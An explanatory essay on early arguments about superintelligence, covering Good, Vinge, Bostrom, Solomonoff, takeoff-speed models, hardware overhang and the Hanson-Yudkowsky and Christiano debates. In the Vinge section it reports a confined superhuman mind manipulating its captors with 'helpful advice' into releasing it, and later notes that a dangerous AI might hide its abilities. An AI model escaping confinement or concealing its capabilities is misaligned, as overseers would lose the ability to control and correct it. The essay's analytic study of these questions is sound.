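# Sudden takeoff, copied minds and the global brain in early arguments about superintelligence

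## What did the early arguments about superintelligence say?

A superintelligence is a hypothetical intellect that far exceeds the best human minds in practically every field. Between 1965 and the early 2000s, a few writers, including a statistician, a mathematician who also wrote science fiction, and a philosopher, tried to work out how one might come about and what its arrival would be like. Much of the later debate stems from three of their claims. The first is that the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, now usually called takeoff, might last only days or months. The second is that a digital mind, unlike a human one, would cost almost nothing to copy. The third is that networks of minds might come to act as a single mind.

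### Good's ultraintelligent machine

The argument about speed began with one paragraph in I. J. Good's (1965) *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, a long paper on memory and meaning. Good, a statistician, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

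In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) spelled out the middle step of Good's argument, which Good had covered quickly. Suppose people design a machine more intelligent than any human. It is better than they are at designing machines, so it can design one more intelligent than the best that humans could design. Since humans designed the first machine, it can design a machine more intelligent than itself, and the same reasoning applies to its successor. Chalmers pointed out that this assumes intelligence is a real property on which different systems can be compared. It also assumes that the machines use their abilities, and that no disaster, lack of interest or deliberate ban stops the process.

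Even if those assumptions hold, Good's paragraph implies only that each machine can build a better one, not how long each round takes or how much better the next machine is.

Good answered two objections. The first came from B. V. Bowden, who had argued on British television in 1962 that a machine only as clever as a person would be pointless, because the usual way of producing human brains is easier. Good agreed that a machine of only average intelligence would be a poor investment. But he thought it fairly probable that whoever could build one could build an ultraintelligent machine for double the cost, though he gave no calculation. The second objection came from a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design its successor because it does not want to lose its job. Good answered that the machine could keep improving itself by acquiring new equipment.

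Good imagined the hardware as a very large artificial neural network, a web of simple units loosely modelled on brain cells, which would learn by reward and punishment much as a child does. He opened the paper by saying that human survival depended on building the machine early, but a few pages later he said that the human race might become redundant. He valued the machine at a "megakeynes", a million times the estimated value to the world of the economist John Maynard Keynes, and added that this value could be positive or negative. According to Chalmers, the article was largely unappreciated at the time.

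### Vinge's four routes

Vernor Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, treated Good's machine as one route among several. Vinge taught mathematics at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction, and he gave the essay as a talk at NASA's *Vision 21* (1993), a symposium on the science that space exploration would need over the next thousand years. He listed four ways in which technology might produce greater-than-human intelligence:

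- computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent;
- large computer networks that "wake up", together with their users, as one superhuman entity;
- links between person and computer so close that the user counts as superhumanly intelligent;
- biological improvements to the human intellect itself.

Vinge called the arrival of such intelligence the Singularity, a point at which existing models of the world stop working. The mathematician John von Neumann had used the word in the 1950s for the effect of ever faster technical progress. Vinge considered superhuman intellect essential to the Singularity, and thought that without it there would only be a glut of technical riches. He thought Good had understood the runaway but avoided its consequences. In Vinge's view, a machine of that kind would not be humanity's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits.

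Vinge grouped the network and interface routes under the name intelligence amplification. He thought they were probably easier than building an AI from nothing, because evolution has already solved the hardest problems in humans. One example he gave was Usenet, an early system of online discussion groups. He believed that the computer systems of 1993 would have collapsed under their own complexity without the help administrators got from its "group mind". Of all the projects he suggested, he thought the Internet, used as a combined human and machine tool, was moving fastest and might bring on the Singularity first. Later researchers developed this idea into the global brain, the hypothesis that people and computers joined by networks form, or will form, one intelligent system.

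Vinge also distinguished two meanings of "superhuman". *Weak superhumanity* is a human-like mind that runs faster, and *strong superhumanity* is a mind of a better kind. He made the distinction while arguing that no one could safely confine a superhuman machine. He compared the machine to a person confined to a house by captors who think a million times more slowly. The prisoner would have nearly two years to think for every minute of the captors' time, and would eventually offer "helpful advice" that happened to lead to their own release. That prisoner is only weakly superhuman, and to show the limits of speed alone, Vinge asked whether a dog's mind, run very fast for a thousand years of dog life, would ever arrive at a human insight. He thought most speculation about superintelligence assumed weak superhumanity, and that thinking about strong superhumanity would produce better guesses.

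In the essay, he expected strongly superhuman entities to communicate far faster than speech or writing allows. He asked what happens when pieces of ego can be copied and merged, and when a self can grow or shrink to fit the problem it is working on, but he did not answer. He observed only that the usual ideas of good and evil assume isolated, unchanging minds with limited communication between them, and that such a world would not contain minds like that.

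Vinge allowed that the Singularity might never come. Some participants at a 1992 workshop had conjectured that single neurons compute far more than most researchers believed, which could leave the computers of the day ten orders of magnitude short of a brain. Without a Singularity, Vinge wrote, hardware would improve for a while and then level off, because engineers could not automate the increasingly complex work of designing it. Some machines would be very powerful, but none would ever become conscious.

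### Bostrom's definition and his list

Good and Vinge had described superintelligence mostly by what it would do. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Nick Bostrom (1998) defined it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including wisdom and social skill as well as scientific creativity. Later writers adopted this definition. It leaves open what the intellect is made of, which could be a digital computer, networked computers or cultured brain tissue, and the intellect need not be conscious. Bostrom did rule out companies and the scientific community. They can do things no individual can, but they are not intellects, and in many fields they perform much worse than one human brain. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with "the scientific community". A network would therefore need more than productivity as a group to count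 as a superintelligence.

Most of the 1998 paper is about how AI could reach human level. Bostrom compared estimates of the brain's processing power, from 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second, with the growth of computer hardware, and argued that programmers might get the software by copying the brain's learning methods. From human level onward he expected a feedback loop, in which each AI system helps build a better one. Faster chips alone would eventually turn a human-level program into what he called weak superintelligence, essentially Vinge's fast human. He also pointed out, as Good had not, that once one AI has mastered a field, later ones can load its program or its table of connection strengths and immediately perform at the same level without training, so the achievements of AIs add up in a way that human achievements mostly do not.

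In 2003, Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* gathered these ideas into a list of eight ways in which superintelligence would differ from other technologies. It might be the last invention humans need to make, and it would speed up progress in every other field and lead to still more advanced superintelligence. It could act as an independent agent, and neither its motives nor its inner life need resemble a human's. Because artificial minds are software, each additional copy would cost almost nothing apart from the hardware, and they could soon exist in great numbers. Bostrom also argued that superintelligence might emerge suddenly, perhaps within days of human-level AI, because the step from human-level AI to superintelligence seemed to him much smaller than the step from existing AI to human level. He called this possibility the singularity hypothesis, using "singularity"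 more narrowly than Vinge had.

Bostrom's list is a sketch, and he called the whole treatment "cartoonish". He gave copying and suddenness a paragraph each. He also hedged the point about copying, saying it might turn out more efficient to put all the available computing power into one super-intellect than to run many copies.

### Why a digital mind is a file

The claim about copying rests on the fact that a computer can duplicate information exactly, including software. Software is the information that tells the hardware, the machine's physical chips and memory, what to do.

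Today's AI models are unusual software because nobody writes the important part by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how developers make them. A model is a neural network, as Good expected, and each connection in it has a strength, called a weight. During training, the model processes an enormous number of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. The main phase takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The result is a very long list of numbers. Running the finished model, which engineers call inference, uses those numbers without repeating the training.

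A model's weights are stored in a file. If that file is put on a second suitable machine, another instance of the model can run there, as capable as the first. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download. A surgeon, by contrast, takes decades to train, and the next surgeon has to start from the beginning. A *copy* here means one running instance of a digital mind that shares its starting state with others. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) notes that ending one instance need not end all of them.

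Bostrom's phrase "hardware aside" leaves out a lot, though. Duplicating the file is cheap, but running it takes compute, the computing hardware and time that AI work consumes, which costs money. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that every running copy needs computation, memory, energy and maintenance, and that useful work may also depend on local information and permissions. It concludes that the number of copies is a poor measure of what they can accomplish.

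Bostrom meant the claim to cover human minds too, through emulation, also called uploading. In *Whole Brain Emulation*, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) described the basic idea as scanning the structure of a particular brain in detail and building a software model so faithful that it behaves in essentially the same way as the original. A simulation, in their terms, reproduces only a system's outward results, while an emulation also reproduces the internal processes that cause them. They thought engineers would need a complete record of the brain's parts and the rules by which each part changes from moment to moment, but would not need to understand how the brain produces intelligence. They acknowledged that the technology was purely theoretical in 2008. If anyone ever made one, though, an emulated person would also be a file, as easy to copy as a trained model.

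### Three separate claims

Readers tend to treat speed, copying and merging as a single package. Eliezer Yudkowsky, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), complained about a similar habit of blending three schools of thought about the Singularity: Vinge's belief that the future after superhuman minds is unpredictable, Good's feedback loop, and the general acceleration of technology. He argued that their modest versions support one another, while their strong versions tend to conflict. Chalmers similarly distinguished machines that get smarter from machines that get faster, either of which could happen alone. Neither writer was separating quite the claims at issue here, but we can apply the same test by asking whether one claim could be true while the other two are false.

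A sudden takeoff requires neither copied minds nor a network of minds, as Good's proposed machine illustrates. He suggested building it from units with tiny radio transmitters and receivers, where the strength of a connection would depend on how accurately the two were tuned. Copying such a machine might mean building and tuning the whole apparatus again. Even as a single machine, it could still redesign itself and advance rapidly within weeks.

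Even if minds could be copied cheaply, progress toward superintelligence could be slow. If engineers emulated an ordinary accountant and ran a million copies at normal human speed, the economy would change a great deal. But superintelligence might still be a century away if the copies were no better at AI research than the original and the problems were hard. The copies also would not have to form one mind. They would start with the same memories, but after the first day each would have different clients, and they could quarrel with one another.

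A group mind could also arise on its own, without copied minds, human-level AI or a sudden takeoff. People and ordinary computers might grow so closely connected over several generations that the whole begins to reason as a unit, which would be a slow version of Vinge's network route. The result would be a superintelligence only if it were integrated enough to meet Bostrom's definition.

A *sudden* takeoff is a short one, lasting days to months. It need not break with the earlier trend, because progress could pass through the human range in a few months while following a curve that had been steepening for years. Bostrom (2009), in *Superintelligence*, also allowed for a gradual transition with many centres of power, and thought it would matter just as much as an abrupt one.

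Still, the claims can reinforce one another. If developers can copy an AI system that does research, they can turn one good researcher into thousands, each starting with everything its predecessors knew, and that may speed up the feedback loop. Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, discussed such a population explosion in 1985. A fast takeoff could in turn produce better hardware, which could run more copies. Copies that begin with the same memories and goals might also work as one more easily than strangers do, especially if they could exchange pieces of their minds, as Vinge imagined.

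## Why would superintelligence arrive suddenly?

Whether a takeoff is short and whether it breaks from the earlier trend are separate questions. Suppose some measure of AI ability has doubled every month for ten years, and a superintelligence would score eight times as high as a human-level system. If the doubling continued, the takeoff would last three months, with no change in the growth rate. Now suppose the measure had grown by 5 percent a year for decades until a discovery raised the rate to 20 percent. That would be a clear break from the trend, but a thousandfold improvement would still take about 38 years.

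The early writers mostly argued for a short takeoff. How short depends partly on the start and end points used. In 2003 Bostrom measured from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) used a higher endpoint, a system vastly more capable than all of humanity combined. It called a takeoff fast if it lasted minutes to days, moderate if it lasted months or years, and slow if it lasted decades or centuries. Bostrom thought a slow takeoff improbable, though he conceded that nothing like a fast or moderate one had ever happened. The nearest parallels, the agricultural and industrial revolutions, took at least decades and in places millennia.

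### The argument step by step

The usual argument is Good's feedback loop with the stages written out:

1. An AI system becomes as good at AI research as the people who do it.
2. Its developers put it to work on the next system.
3. The next system is better at AI research, because it works faster or has better ideas.
4. That system builds its own successor, and makes a larger improvement or needs less time.
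5. The cycle repeats until something stops it.

The first step requires only skill at AI research, so a system could start the loop while still very bad at other work, such as plumbing. The fourth step is the easiest to doubt. A better researcher may face harder problems because its predecessors have already solved the easy ones, so each round could take as long as the last.

The steps also do not establish how long the takeoff would last. Bostrom's 2003 argument for a takeoff of "days rather than years" relied on his premise that the step from human level to superintelligence is the smaller one, which he offered as an impression and did not defend at length. His 1998 paper had given a more specific but slower mechanism. He argued that even if nobody improved the software, a human-level AI would think twice as fast once its owners moved it to the next generation of hardware, which he expected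 after 18 months. At that pace, an eightfold speed-up takes four and a half years. A takeoff of days requires either a strong feedback loop or a large stock of unused hardware.

There is a better case that progress has no particular reason to stop at human level. Bostrom noted in the 2014 book that neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while an ordinary processor runs at about two billion cycles a second. Signals travel along nerve fibres at 120 metres a second or less, but can travel between processors at the speed of light. Following Yudkowsky, he also suggested that the distance from a village idiot to Einstein is probably smaller than the distance from Einstein to a superintelligence. If so, a system improving at a steady pace might seem stupid for years and then pass through the whole human range quickly. But even if physics allows minds far beyond the human one, building them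 could take engineers a century.

### Solomonoff's shrinking doublings

The simplest calculation of a short takeoff deals with speed alone. Suppose computer speed doubles every two years, and AI systems running on those computers take over the engineering. Their first doubling takes two years. They now think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, then six months, then three:

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

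The waits between doublings shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Nearly all the growth comes at the end. After ten doublings the computers would be running at 1,024 times their original speed, and all the remaining doublings would happen in the next day and a half.

Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, credits this model to Solomonoff, and Chalmers quotes a nearly identical series that Yudkowsky wrote in 1996. The original is a little different. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, started from the cost of computing, which he took to halve every four years. Once there were as many artificial computer scientists as human ones, he reasoned, the halving time would itself fall to two years. He put this into two equations:

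d*c*/d*t* = *Rx*

d(ln *x*)/d*t* = *Ac*

Here *c* is the size of the research community, human and artificial together, and starts at 1. The computing power that a dollar buys is *x*, which also starts at 1, and *R* is the rate of spending on AI researchers. In the first equation, money buys more researchers as computing gets cheaper. In the second, computing gets cheaper faster when more researchers work on it. Solomonoff set the constant *A* at 0.1733, so that the cost of computing halves at the familiar rate of once every four years when *c* stays at 1.

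Together the equations make the growth of *c* depend on *c* squared, and for any positive spending *c* reaches infinity on a definite date. If a year's spending at the starting price would buy as much research capacity as the whole human community (*R* = 1), Solomonoff's date is 4.62 years away. With a tenth of that spending it is 11.11 years away, and with a hundredth, 21.51. Cutting spending a hundredfold makes the wait less than five times as long, because most of the growth comes from the feedback loop itself.

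Solomonoff did not believe in the infinity in his equations, writing that an infinity in science usually means the equations have stopped holding. He worried most about the assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper, because past price drops had required radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits. He still thought it very likely that the research community could grow at least a hundredfold in the 11 years of his middle case.

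The model also leaves out most of what slows hardware progress. Ord points out that each doubling of chip performance has needed more researchers and more capital than the one before, that factories need time to produce a new generation of chips, and that physics sets a final limit. The result is especially sensitive to factory time. Suppose half of the first two-year doubling is thinking, which speeds up with the computers, and the other half is building and testing, which does not. Then each doubling takes at least a year, and ten take about twelve years. The writer Kevin Kelly made a similar objection to fast takeoffs, arguing that slower processes soon limit how much faster thought can speed up progress.

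We therefore need to know how much of the cycle resists speeding up. If building and testing took only one month of the first two-year cycle, and still took a month in each later one, ten doublings would take about four years and eight months, and the last five would take little more than six months. Speed would never become infinite, but a thirty-two-fold increase in that time is sudden by any ordinary standard.

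Ord calls the time needed to go once around the feedback loop the generation time. It varies with what the AI is improving. An AI system might rewrite the software tools around a model in seconds, but the main phase of training a new model takes months, and replacing the method that prints the most advanced chips could take decades. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can shrink towards zero, since the very fast loops cover only a small part of what makes AI better. If generation times level off, and each round improves the system by the same percentage, growth becomes exponential instead of heading for infinity. That could still be dangerous. If AI merely made research ten times faster, without changing the shape of the curve, each year would bring as much progress as a decade would have otherwise.

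Solomonoff's model considers only how many researchers there are and how fast they think. Chalmers calls runaway growth in speed a "speed explosion", and shows what would happen if the machines also got smarter. If every generation were twice as fast and 10 percent more intelligent, both speed and intelligence would pass any finite level within the same four years. But after ten generations, the machines would be about a thousand times as fast and only 2.6 times as intelligent, on whatever scale is used for intelligence. For most of that takeoff, they would look much more like Vinge's weak superhumanity than his strong kind.

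### Optimization power and recalcitrance

Bostrom wanted an expression that would cover every kind of improvement, in quality as well as speed. In the 2014 book he proposed:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the design effort going into a system, weighted by its quality. Both people and the system itself can supply it. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. It is high when a lot of skilled work produces only a small gain, and it can rise or fall as the system improves. Bostrom compared it to a jigsaw puzzle, in which the edges are easy, the middle is hard, and the last pieces are easy again because few places are left to put them.

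Nobody has units for these quantities, and Bostrom called the expression "merely qualitative". It is close to a definition, so it can't be used to predict anything until someone specifies how effort and recalcitrance change as the system gets smarter. In *Don't Fear the Reaper*, Sebastian Benthall (2017) wrote it as a differential equation and worked out two cases. If the system contributes effort in proportion to its intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance also rises in proportion to intelligence, the two effects cancel and intelligence grows at a constant rate.

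The table adds a case with constant effort and one with falling recalcitrance. In every row, intelligence starts at 1 and at first grows at 1 unit a year.

| Design effort | Recalcitrance | Kind of growth | Time to go from 1 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | Constant | Steady | 99 years |
| Rises in proportion to intelligence | Rises in proportion to intelligence | Steady | 99 years |
| Rises in proportion to intelligence | Constant | Exponential | 4.6 years |
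| Rises in proportion to intelligence | Falls in proportion as intelligence rises | Faster than exponential | Just under 1 year |

All four systems start out improving at the same rate, so an observer who knew only that rate could not tell whether takeoff would take one year or 99. Knowing the shape of the curve would not be enough either, because exponential growth can be slow. A blog post from Princeton CITP, the university's technology policy centre, gives the example of a savings account at 1 percent interest.

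Bostrom argued that effort would rise and recalcitrance would stay low. Effort would rise at first because human-level AI would attract money and talent. Later the system would reach what he called the crossover, the point where it contributes more to its own improvement than everyone else does. From then on, effort would grow with the system's ability. Recalcitrance might be low because one missing insight could make many finished pieces work together, because a machine could quickly read what humanity has written, or because its owners could buy more hardware.

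The weak point is how a project gets to the crossover. *Superintelligence 6*, a set of notes for an online reading group on the book, uses Google to illustrate the difficulty. If the company makes web search 10 percent faster, and its employees spend half a percent of their working hours searching, the improvement saves them 0.05 percent of their time. They then make the next improvement 1.0005 times as fast, which is a negligible feedback loop. Google, like most projects, gets nearly everything it uses from elsewhere. Whether one AI project could ever supply most of its own inputs was a central question in a long debate between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson.

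The notes also used renewable energy to test whether more money speeds up progress. Government funding rose steeply around 1980, but measures of technical progress hardly responded. This is weak evidence because it covers only one technology, but it suggests that extra interest alone would not get a project to the crossover.

Benthall made a broader objection. He was unfair to write that Bostrom had not mentioned the possibility that recalcitrance rises with intelligence, because the book discusses how designers use up the easiest improvements first. But he also argued that much of intelligence is prediction, and that a system can predict better by calculating more accurately, calculating faster, starting from better assumptions or getting better data. Its calculations cannot be more than perfectly accurate, hardware limits its speed, and in Benthall's model it cannot choose better starting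 assumptions without evidence. To keep improving, it therefore needs data or new hardware, both of which must come from the outside world.

Benthall's argument is a good one against the idea that a machine could become superintelligent by thinking alone in a sealed room, but it is weaker against an AI system that can run experiments and order chips. It shows only that limits exist, and a human-level system might be very far below them. Benthall did not consider the argument decisive.

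### Hardware waiting for software

A takeoff could also be short without much of a feedback loop. In *Why We Need Friendly AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014) gave two reasons to expect a rapid transition, recursive self-improvement and computing overhang, which is more often called hardware overhang. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* defines it as a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists by the time someone writes the software.

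Superintelligence could arrive suddenly if the right program is extremely hard to find and chips keep getting cheaper while researchers look for it. Suppose that when they succeed, one instance needs a thousand chips and the world has ten million suitable ones. Ten thousand instances could run as soon as the chips' owners agree to switch them over. Or the developers might give one instance far more computing power so that it runs much faster, if the program can use it. Neither option requires the AI to improve anything. If researchers find the program early, while chips are still expensive, the first system may run alone and slowly, and the number of instances will grow only as fast as hardware gets cheaper.

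An overhang can speed up growth only once, because after the spare chips are in use, further growth has to come from new chips or better software. Participants in the *Superintelligence 6* discussion also questioned whether there would be idle hardware at all. If more computing power makes an AI system better, its developers will have bought it long before the system reaches human level. Similarly, a machine that could read very fast would probably have read most of the internet while it was still learning to read.

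The doubters were right about reading. Developers trained language models on huge amounts of internet text while the models were still far less capable than human researchers, so that source of sudden improvement was used up before models reached human level. The doubters were largely right about hardware too, since developers improved models by using more and more chips. However, one form of hardware overhang remains. When developers finish training a leading model, they can use the same chips to run a great many copies of it.

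### How long does AI take to cross the human range?

Bostrom's 2003 premise implies that the range of human ability is narrow compared with how much AI must improve to reach it. Chess is a fairly clean test because people and programs are rated on the same scale. The first complete chess programs appeared in the late 1950s. In 1967 MIT's Mac Hack won a tournament game against a person and played at roughly the level of an amateur club player. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. So programs took about ten years to reach the level of ordinary amateurs and another thirty to reach the champion's. Even in 2003, Bostrom did not think Deep Blue was vastly better than the best humans.

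The human range in chess was therefore wide, which counts against the premise, but less than it may seem. People did all the engineering, and no chess program helped to design its successor, so the thirty years show how long programs took to cross the range without a feedback loop. There is also no neutral scale for measuring the range, and one that looks wide on one scale can look narrow on another. Chess programs have improved at a roughly steady pace in Elo points, the usual rating scale, but Ord notes that Elo is the logarithm of a more basic measure of playing strength. On that measure, the same programs improved exponentially.

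AI has improved much faster on some recent tests. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of visual puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few examples. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet and colleagues, May 2025) reported a score of 3 percent for OpenAI's o3 model. *Introducing GPT-5.2* (OpenAI, December 2025) reported that the company's new model had solved more than half of the puzzles.

That is a remarkable rise in seven months, but the low starting scores make the progress look greater than it was. The designers looked for tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI systems, so the first scores were bound to be low. The test then gave developers a well-defined weakness to work on.

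A high score on a test, puzzle or game also reflects only the skills it requires. Ord makes this point about the time horizon, a popular measure of the length of tasks an AI system can complete, developed by the research group METR. A system could complete every task of the kind METR uses, however long, and still be worse than people at learning on the job, learning from few examples or coming up with original ideas.

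Another limitation of ARC-AGI-2 for studying takeoff is that its scores stop at 100 percent, so a model that had just caught up with people on these tasks could get the same score as a superintelligence. Chess ratings run from beginners to champions and beyond, so they can show how long a program spent within the human range and how far it later pulled ahead.

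## Would one project leap ahead, or would the whole world speed up together?

The feedback loop could run inside one laboratory or across a whole economy. If it ran inside one laboratory, a team with a slight lead might soon own an AI system far beyond everyone else's, and whoever controlled it could dictate terms to the rest of the world. If it ran across an economy, thousands of firms would improve together by buying and copying one another's work, and none would get very far ahead. Yudkowsky and Hanson debated these two possibilities in a series of blog posts in late 2008, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" is their word for a sudden takeoff by a single AI system.

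Hanson also expected very fast growth, though readers often remember the debate as one between fast and slow. He thought history gave reason to watch for a several-year transition to a world economy growing a hundred to a thousand times faster than today's. He mainly objected to the idea that one project could do this alone.

### Yudkowsky's case for a single winner

Yudkowsky predicted "a fast, local increase in capability". He meant that one AI system would improve over weeks or hours, mostly by its own efforts, until it could quickly produce technology that would take people decades.

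Yudkowsky's argument starts from a difference between human and machine progress. People have built up knowledge and better tools for thousands of years with roughly the same brains, but an AI system could improve its own mind. He gave the example of a program whose developers ask it for a better way to store and recall memories. If the program finds one, and its own memory uses the old method, it can switch to the new one and start the next problem with a better mind.

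Yudkowsky argued from evolution that the gains could be large. A human brain is only about four times the size of a chimpanzee's and has much the same architecture, yet humans can do science and chimpanzees can't. He inferred that natural selection, which works without any insight, had met no diminishing returns on the way to human intelligence, and that a designer with insight should do better. Hanson asked whether any published research supported the claim about diminishing returns. Yudkowsky replied that he didn't know whether anyone had studied it, but that the brain comparison was good enough for his purpose. The comparison is weak support for a premise on which so much of the argument depends.

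He also expected a threshold, which he explained with a nuclear chain reaction. Suppose a reactor contains a thousand neutrons, and each one leads on average to 0.9994 new ones. After ten thousand generations, only two or three are left. If each leads to 1.0006 instead, there are about 400,000. Similarly, an AI system might find a few improvements to itself and then find no more, while a slightly better one kept improving. Extra computing power could push a system past the threshold, even if nobody had improved its design.

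To explain why other projects couldn't copy the improvements, Yudkowsky relied on the state of AI in 2008, when every ambitious project had its own design and hardly anyone took learned knowledge from one program and put it into another. If two AI systems each formed their own concept of an apple, he wrote, their thoughts would be "effectively written in a different language". An AI system could change its own code much more easily than it could sell the change to a system built differently. The improvements, and the further improvements they made possible, would therefore stay with the project that made them.

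### Hanson's case for shared growth

Hanson opened the debate with an imaginary company called UberTool. It has found a set of tools good for improving one another, and it plans to keep its main improvements to itself until its costs are so low that it can take over most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that this could work.

The nearest real example Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that people could use computers to build better computer tools. Engelbart's team did that for years. In 1968 it showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, video conferencing and linked text, long before most people had heard of them. But the tools did not make the team radically productive, even at improving its own tools. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson concluded that good tools depend on "thousands of small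 insights that usually accumulate from a large community".

Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's loop had been too weak. Better software helped the team work but did not give them better brains. This is a fair distinction, although it means that Engelbart's failure is little evidence for or against one AI project leaping ahead. Hanson needed a reason to think that minds also improve in many small steps.

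Hanson compared minds to cities. New York is enormously valuable, but nobody could discover a grand theory of cities and use it to build a new one that outcompetes every other city. Cities work because millions of details fit together, and he thought minds did too. He called an AI system's most basic design its *architecture*, and everything else in it, which developers can add or replace in small parts, its *content*. If AI improves mainly by accumulating content, a large community of developers will usually beat a lone genius.

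Hanson also put rough numbers on Yudkowsky's alternative by imagining twenty deep insights, each of which doubles a system's effectiveness and gives its developers just enough help to find the next one. Together they would make the system about a million times as effective. Hanson thought even that would be nowhere near enough for one project to take over the world. He also saw no sign of major discoveries coming so close together in AI research, where most new designs looked to him like rearrangements of old ones.

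The other half of Hanson's case concerned copying. He argued that the gap between the best competitor and the rest grows if success depends on a few crucial choices, or if winning once makes it easier to win again. It shrinks if firms need supplies from each other, use common standards or can find out what their rivals are doing. Early life on Earth seems to have wiped out every competing form, but the gains from farming and industry were spread more evenly, mainly, he thought, because information leaked more easily. He expected AI designs to converge too, as most technologies did once people found out what worked.

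Shared growth would not necessarily be good for people. Yudkowsky pointed out that even if no AI system pulled away from the others, they might all pull away from humanity. People would be like "a country that no one can invest in", because nobody could install the new improvements in a human brain. Hanson answered that AI systems would need property rights and other institutions to keep the peace among themselves, and could not easily destroy humanity without damaging those institutions. That might give them a reason to leave people alone, but it would not help people keep up with them.

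### Christiano's test for a slow takeoff

Hanson expected brain emulations to come before AI, which made his version of the argument less useful as machine learning advanced. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, took up the case for gradual change in his 2018 post *Takeoff Speeds*. He and Yudkowsky argued about it in 2021, in writing and then in a long online chat. Scott Alexander pieced together the main exchanges in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022).

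Under a test Christiano proposed, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. World output now doubles about every 25 years, growing a little under 3 percent a year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 percent a year, and doubling in one year requires 100 percent. Even a slow takeoff would therefore be the fastest economic change in history. The test excludes only a jump from roughly normal growth to a one-year doubling with no stage in between. Christiano thought a slow takeoff more likely, but gave a fast one about a one-in-three chance.

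His reason was that people can usually build a slightly worse version of a technology slightly earlier. An AI system that transforms the economy should therefore follow one that merely changes it a great deal. Likewise, before any AI system is excellent at improving AI, another will be mediocre at it. By the time the excellent one arrives, the mediocre one will already have sped up progress, and other companies will be using something similar.

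Yudkowsky replied that governments might keep useful but imperfect AI out of the economy, as they could with self-driving cars, so that output barely changed until it was too late. A dangerous AI system might also hide its abilities. Neither point contradicts Christiano's view of the technology, but either could make the test misleading. Yudkowsky's deeper objection was that "before" might mean five days rather than five years. He again cited the chain reaction, in which a small, smooth change in the material causes a huge change in output, and chimpanzees and humans, where a sudden change seemed to follow hundreds of millions of years of slow progress.

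Christiano's answer on chimpanzees exposes a real weakness in the evolutionary argument. Natural selection did not favor animals for their ability to do science. Chimpanzee brains might have been a few simple changes away from being much better at it, but those changes would not have helped a chimpanzee survive. AI companies are always trying to make useful systems, so they would probably find early on any simple change that made their product ten times better. Alexander compared evolution to a company that designs brilliant products for years before remembering to set up a sales department. Its sales would shoot up, but only because it had neglected something obvious. Yudkowsky agreed that deliberate work on general ability should change the curve of progress somewhat, but did not accept that it would make the curve smooth.

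The comparison with a chain reaction is also less exact than it looks. A neutron chain dies out if each neutron fails to replace itself, but an AI system keeps an improvement once it finds it. As Alexander pointed out, any system that can go on finding improvements is past the threshold in some sense. We need to know how long each improvement takes, and we can't learn that from the neutron figures.

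Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave Christiano's version a 69 percent chance when Alexander wrote, about four points lower than before the debate. They had little evidence to judge by, because Christiano and Yudkowsky both expected steady progress for years. Alexander paraphrased Yudkowsky's view as "everything will grow at a nice steady rate until we suddenly die". World output has not yet doubled within a four-year period, let alone within one year, so the test remains undecided.

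### How the predictions have turned out

Several of the smaller predictions can be checked, and people who have gone back over the debates disagree about some of the results.

Hanson admired Cyc, a project in which Douglas Lenat and his colleagues entered facts about the world by hand so that a program could reason from them. He expected serious AI projects to import Cyc's knowledge if knowing a lot mattered as much as Lenat thought. Yudkowsky thought that Cyc understood nothing beyond some simple mathematics, and that its facts were only words attached to other words. Yudkowsky was clearly right about Cyc, since today's language models are far more capable and do not need it. By 2011 Hanson accepted that Lenat might have collected the wrong content or put it in the wrong format.

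Hanson was nevertheless right that AI would need a great deal of content. Language models get it from a vast amount of human writing. He was wrong about how they would take it in, because he called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from raw data and the right mathematical design. Yudkowsky has pointed to AlphaGo Zero, a program that in 2017 learned to play Go at a superhuman level without studying any human games. But Go has fixed rules, and a program can practise against itself any number of times. Language models do a much wider range of work and started from what people had already written.

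Yudkowsky expected better algorithms to matter much more than bigger computers. During the debate he guessed that a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996, could run a mind about as clever as a human one. Hanson thought AI mostly advanced when cheaper hardware let researchers apply old methods more vigorously. The years since 2012 look much more like Hanson's account. In 2012 AlexNet, an image-recognition network, showed what ordinary neural networks could do on graphics chips, and developers have used more and more computing power since.

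Yudkowsky's defenders answer that researchers needed all that hardware because they hadn't found the best algorithms. Some add that people in 2008 could have done a lot with the computers they had if they'd had today's research papers. Both claims may be true, but someone who believed Yudkowsky in 2008 would have expected a small team with a brilliant idea to lead the field, and would have been surprised by the giant data centres.

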